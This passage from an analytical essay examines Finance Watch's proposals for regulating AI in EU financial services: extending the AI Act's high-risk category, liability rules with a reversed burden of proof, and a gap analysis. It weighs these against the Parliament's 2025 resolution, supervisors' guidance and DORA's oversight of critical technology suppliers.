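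Two cases before the CJEU may clarify Article 86. In one, C-806/24, a telecoms company is pursuing a Bulgarian consumer over unpaid bills, and the consumer argues that the article covers the company's automated calculation of fees. The Sofia District Court sent the CJEU 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thought that neither case could succeed under Article 86 yet, and that both had problems beyond timing. For now, an applicant refused a loan by a bank has a stronger case under the GDPR.

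## Does finance need new AI rules? The recommendations and the response

A right to an explanation can help someone who was refused a bank loan, but it doesn't compensate them, and it may not help a customer overcharged by a home insurer. *Artificial intelligence in financial services* lists three recommendations from Philipponnat that would go further: the EU should expand the AI Act to cover all financial services, make providers of AI-powered services liable for damage caused by an AI system's output, and carry out a regulatory gap analysis to check whether existing law adequately regulates every financial activity that uses AI.

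Finance Watch has since made these requests more specific. MLex's *Don’t delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025) quotes the main recommendations of Finance Watch's second report, from July 2025, and Norwood set out a longer list in March 2026.

| | March 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Cover all financial services | Treat AI in all retail financial services as high-risk | Extend the high-risk category to all financial services |
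| Liability | Make providers of AI-powered services liable | Create a harmonised EU regime | The same, with the burden of proof reversed |
| Other financial law | Analyse the gaps | Add rules for risks unique to finance | Limit the data AI may use, ban "price optimisation", give customers a right to human review |

### Widening the high-risk list

The later wording shows that Finance Watch's first request is to extend the AI Act's high-risk duties to the whole financial sector. In finance, these duties currently cover only credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The request is puzzling if read literally, because the Act already applies to finance. For example, banks may not use banned practices and must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

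If the EU did this, a company that built a pricing model for home insurance would have to check its training data, document the model and design it for human oversight. Customers would probably gain a right to an explanation, since the Act grants one for most uses on the high-risk list.

The Commission could make some of these changes without a new law. Article 7 of the Act lets it add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within an area already listed and are at least as risky as the existing entries. Motor and home insurance might qualify under the listed area of access to essential services. Trading between investment firms doesn't obviously belong to any listed area, so Parliament and the member states would probably have to amend the Act to include it. The high-risk category also exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while a bad trading model mainly threatens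 investors' money and market stability.

The July 2025 version avoids this problem by limiting its request to retail services, but it is still broad. A bank's retail business includes tools that sort scanned documents or route phone calls, which few people would call high-risk. The Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks would exclude some of these tools, but each firm would need to work out which. Adding specific uses, such as automated investment advice and motor insurance, to the high-risk list would achieve most of what Finance Watch wants for consumers at a lower cost.

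So far the EU has moved in the other direction. It has kept the same two financial uses on the list and postponed the duties for them by sixteen months, to December 2027. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

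Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the delay, although they still had to meet the chatbot rule from August. Finance Watch had opposed the delay. Unlike Finance Watch, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amended Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time.

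Because of the delay, nobody will know for some time how well the duties work for credit scoring, which would be the best evidence for or against adding more of finance to the list.

### Who pays when a model causes a loss

Suppose a home insurer's model wrongly places a customer's house in a flood zone, and the insurer charges her €300 a year too much. She can already sue, and the insurer can't escape its obligations to her by blaming software. But she would find it hard to prove her case, because she has seen only a quote. In an ordinary claim based on fault, she has to show that the insurer did something wrong, that she lost money, and that the wrong caused the loss.

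In 2022, the Commission had proposed a law for this kind of problem, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved that the company was at fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault led to the system's output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Philipponnat's report, which called for a liability regime, came out about three weeks after the February announcement.

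The directive would have done little for the customer in the example. Home insurance isn't on the high-risk list, so she could not have used the disclosure rule, and she would still have had to prove the insurer's fault. Norwood asks for a regime "similar to" the directive, one that reverses the burden of proof in favour of the claimant. Depending on the drafting, this could go considerably further. If the insurer had to prove that it priced her policy properly, it would need to find out how its model arrived at the price.

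The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the insurer chose the model and can test it, while the customer can do neither. An insurer that can explain its prices could defend itself fairly easily. One that can't would lose more cases, so black boxes would cost more to use. Firms could still use them where the gain in accuracy was worth the legal risk.

EU equality law has used similar reasoning for decades. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the Court of Justice considered a Danish employer whose pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. The Court held that if a woman showed that women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A liability regime for AI could also require some initial evidence from the claimant. For example, the insurance customer might have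 to show that her quote was far above those for similar houses. Without this requirement, any customer who disliked a quote could force the insurer to spend money defending it.

Reversing the burden of proof also wouldn't help a court decide how much an applicant lost by being refused a loan. An applicant who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate can claim the difference, but one who gave up on opening a shop would have to argue about how much profit it would have made.

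The 2025 wording does not make clear whom Philipponnat wants to hold liable. In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, but a "provider of AI-powered services" could equally be the bank that offers the service to the public. This matters because a customer usually has a contract with the bank but not with its software supplier. If only the bank is liable, it has to recover its losses from the supplier, and the European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025) warns that dependence on a few suppliers weakens financial firms' bargaining position in contract negotiations.

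The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't at fault. It also lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. This is close to what Finance Watch wants, but it doesn't cover most financial harm. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability.

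Overcharged insurance customers, rejected borrowers and badly advised savers have usually suffered pure economic loss, so they have to rely on national law, contracts and financial legislation, which vary by country and product. Norwood is right that the EU has no harmonised, AI-specific liability rules to help them.

### The argument that existing rules are enough

The third recommendation, a gap analysis, depends on what financial law already requires. In September 2024, half a year before the report appeared, AFME, the capital markets association, said that existing sector rules and firms' risk controls were sufficient and that further rules would overlap with them.

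Many of these rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. An investment adviser must recommend products that suit the client, whether a person or a program makes the recommendation. Firms that trade by algorithm have to test their systems and be able to shut them down. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold. Norwood counts it as a gap that most sectoral laws predate the wide use of AI, but their age alone is weak evidence of one, since a rule against unsuitable advice still applies when a computer gives the advice.

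Members of the European Parliament made a similar case in 2025. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and rapporteur for Parliament's *Report on the impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), wrote in its explanatory statement that most uses of AI in finance are low-risk and keep a human expert involved. She accepted that explainability is a challenge but said finance is "well positioned" to handle it because firms already need systems for data quality, model risk and discriminatory outcomes. She argued that new legislation written "out of fear of the unknown effects" would deprive the sector of AI's benefits and leave consumers with worse services.

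Parliament's economic affairs committee backed the draft resolution by 36 votes to 14, with one abstention. Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, liberals and conservatives voted for it. The votes against came from the Greens, the Left and two far-right groups. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 25 November 2025. The resolution is not binding, but it rejects much of what Finance Watch asked for. Parliament considers sectoral legislation "mainly sufficient to cover AI deployment in its current form" and warns that further legislation would add complexity and uncertainty. It is also concerned that the AI Act and financial law already overlap, and asks the Commission for practical guidance on how existing financial legislation applies to AI.

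Even so, Parliament accepts some of the premises of Finance Watch's argument. In the resolution, it warns that opaque models could exclude vulnerable consumers through price discrimination, and tells supervisors to address risks from opacity and "loss of accountability". It also asks for continuous monitoring of "duplications or deficiencies" in the law and points out that the Commission can assess the list of high-risk uses. This is a weaker version of the gap analysis, since it has no deadline and Parliament is as interested in removing rules as in adding them.

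Kokalari's argument works better against some recommendations than others. If most uses are low-risk, that is a good reason not to put the whole sector on the high-risk list, but it doesn't justify ignoring the riskier uses. A human expert also offers little protection if she can't follow the model. The phrase "in its current form" also limits the conclusion. In 2025 Parliament found that uses of general-purpose models were largely still in testing, and firms' use of AI has grown since.

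European supervisors have mostly tried to apply existing law to AI. In August 2025, EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published an opinion on AI uses outside the AI Act's high-risk list, including those in motor and home insurance. It creates no new legal requirements but explains how firms should manage their data, keep records, explain outcomes and maintain human oversight under current insurance law, in proportion to the risk. Finance Watch wants to extend many of the same duties through the AI Act. The opinion is addressed to supervisors, however, and a customer could not base a claim on it alone.

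The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking and payments law and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions. Beau, the French supervisor, also describes the Act as a supplement to sectoral rules. This is reassuring for banks that worry about conflicting duties, but the comparison doesn't replace a gap analysis, because two laws can be consistent and still both fail to cover something.

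Norwood argues that the GDPR doesn't say which types of data are relevant to each financial use of AI. It requires lenders to collect only the data they need, but almost anything about a person may help a machine-learning model predict default. Finance Watch therefore wants financial laws to specify which data firms may use. Such a list would give customers and supervisors a clear rule that they could enforce without understanding the model. But it could go out of date quickly, and it might exclude the alternative data that help people with little credit history.

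Finance Watch also wants the EU to classify as an unfair commercial practice any price optimisation, such as charging customers more because they are unlikely to shop around. A ban would cover simple formulas as well as neural networks, though it would be harder to enforce against a black box.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Finance Watch wants similar rights in other financial laws. Norwood notes that the only revised financial laws drafted with AI explicitly in mind are this directive and the one on financial services sold at a distance. Lawmakers agreed both revisions in 2023, so Philipponnat's report cannot have prompted them, but they show that the EU can close a gap in a single financial law without extending the AI Act to the whole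 sector.

Finance Watch also wants action beyond the EU. In 2026, it asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to work towards regulatory and supervisory standards that FSB members would then write into law.

### Oversight of AI suppliers

The EU has come closest to Finance Watch's position on concentration risk, mainly through a law that predates the report. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their dependence on technology suppliers. It also lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate some suppliers as critical, based on how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how many important firms rely on it, and how easily those firms could replace it.

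Once the authorities have designated a supplier as critical, they can demand information, inspect its premises and make recommendations. They can fine it for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. If it ignores a recommendation, their main leverage is indirect, through national supervisors, who can order banks to stop using the service as a last resort. That threat is severe but hard to carry out, because a supplier is critical when banks can't easily do without it.

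The first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

Regulators signalled at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that DORA could eventually reach specialist AI companies too, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, reports that supervisors expect this. The authorities would still have to apply the DORA criteria to each company, but they would not need a new law, which supports the view that regulators can do a good deal with existing powers.

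Replacing an AI supplier may be harder than DORA's drafters anticipated. A bank that moves its files to another data centre should get the same files back, but one that switches to another company's AI model may get different answers and would have to repeat its testing before relying on them. Parliament's resolution asks the Commission and supervisors to assess whether DORA's exit rules can work for AI models. The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, Paperjam reports.

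The scientific advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, examined the wider danger to markets in a December 2025 report. It discussed responses including competition policy, better-equipped supervisors, and changes to existing tools such as capital requirements and trading halts. These are better suited to herd behaviour than the AI Act is, because models can be well documented and still all sell at the same moment.

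### How the report was received

Philipponnat's report attracted modest attention, mostly from specialists. Table.Media covered it under a headline about liability rules, and the consumer law blog summarised it without assessing its arguments. The second report had a similar reception. MLex, a regulatory news service, carried the press release, and ABBL published a neutral summary. The industry has argued against new rules in general, but no regulator or trade body appears to have replied directly to the 2025 report.

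Kokalari declared that she had received input from 39 organisations and public bodies, and Finance Watch was the only campaign group among them. Most of the others were banks, insurers, payment firms and their associations, along with OpenAI and Mistral. The resolution cites studies by several European authorities, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements, but not Philipponnat's report. The clearest later citation of the report is by Finance Watch itself, in its reply to the FSB.
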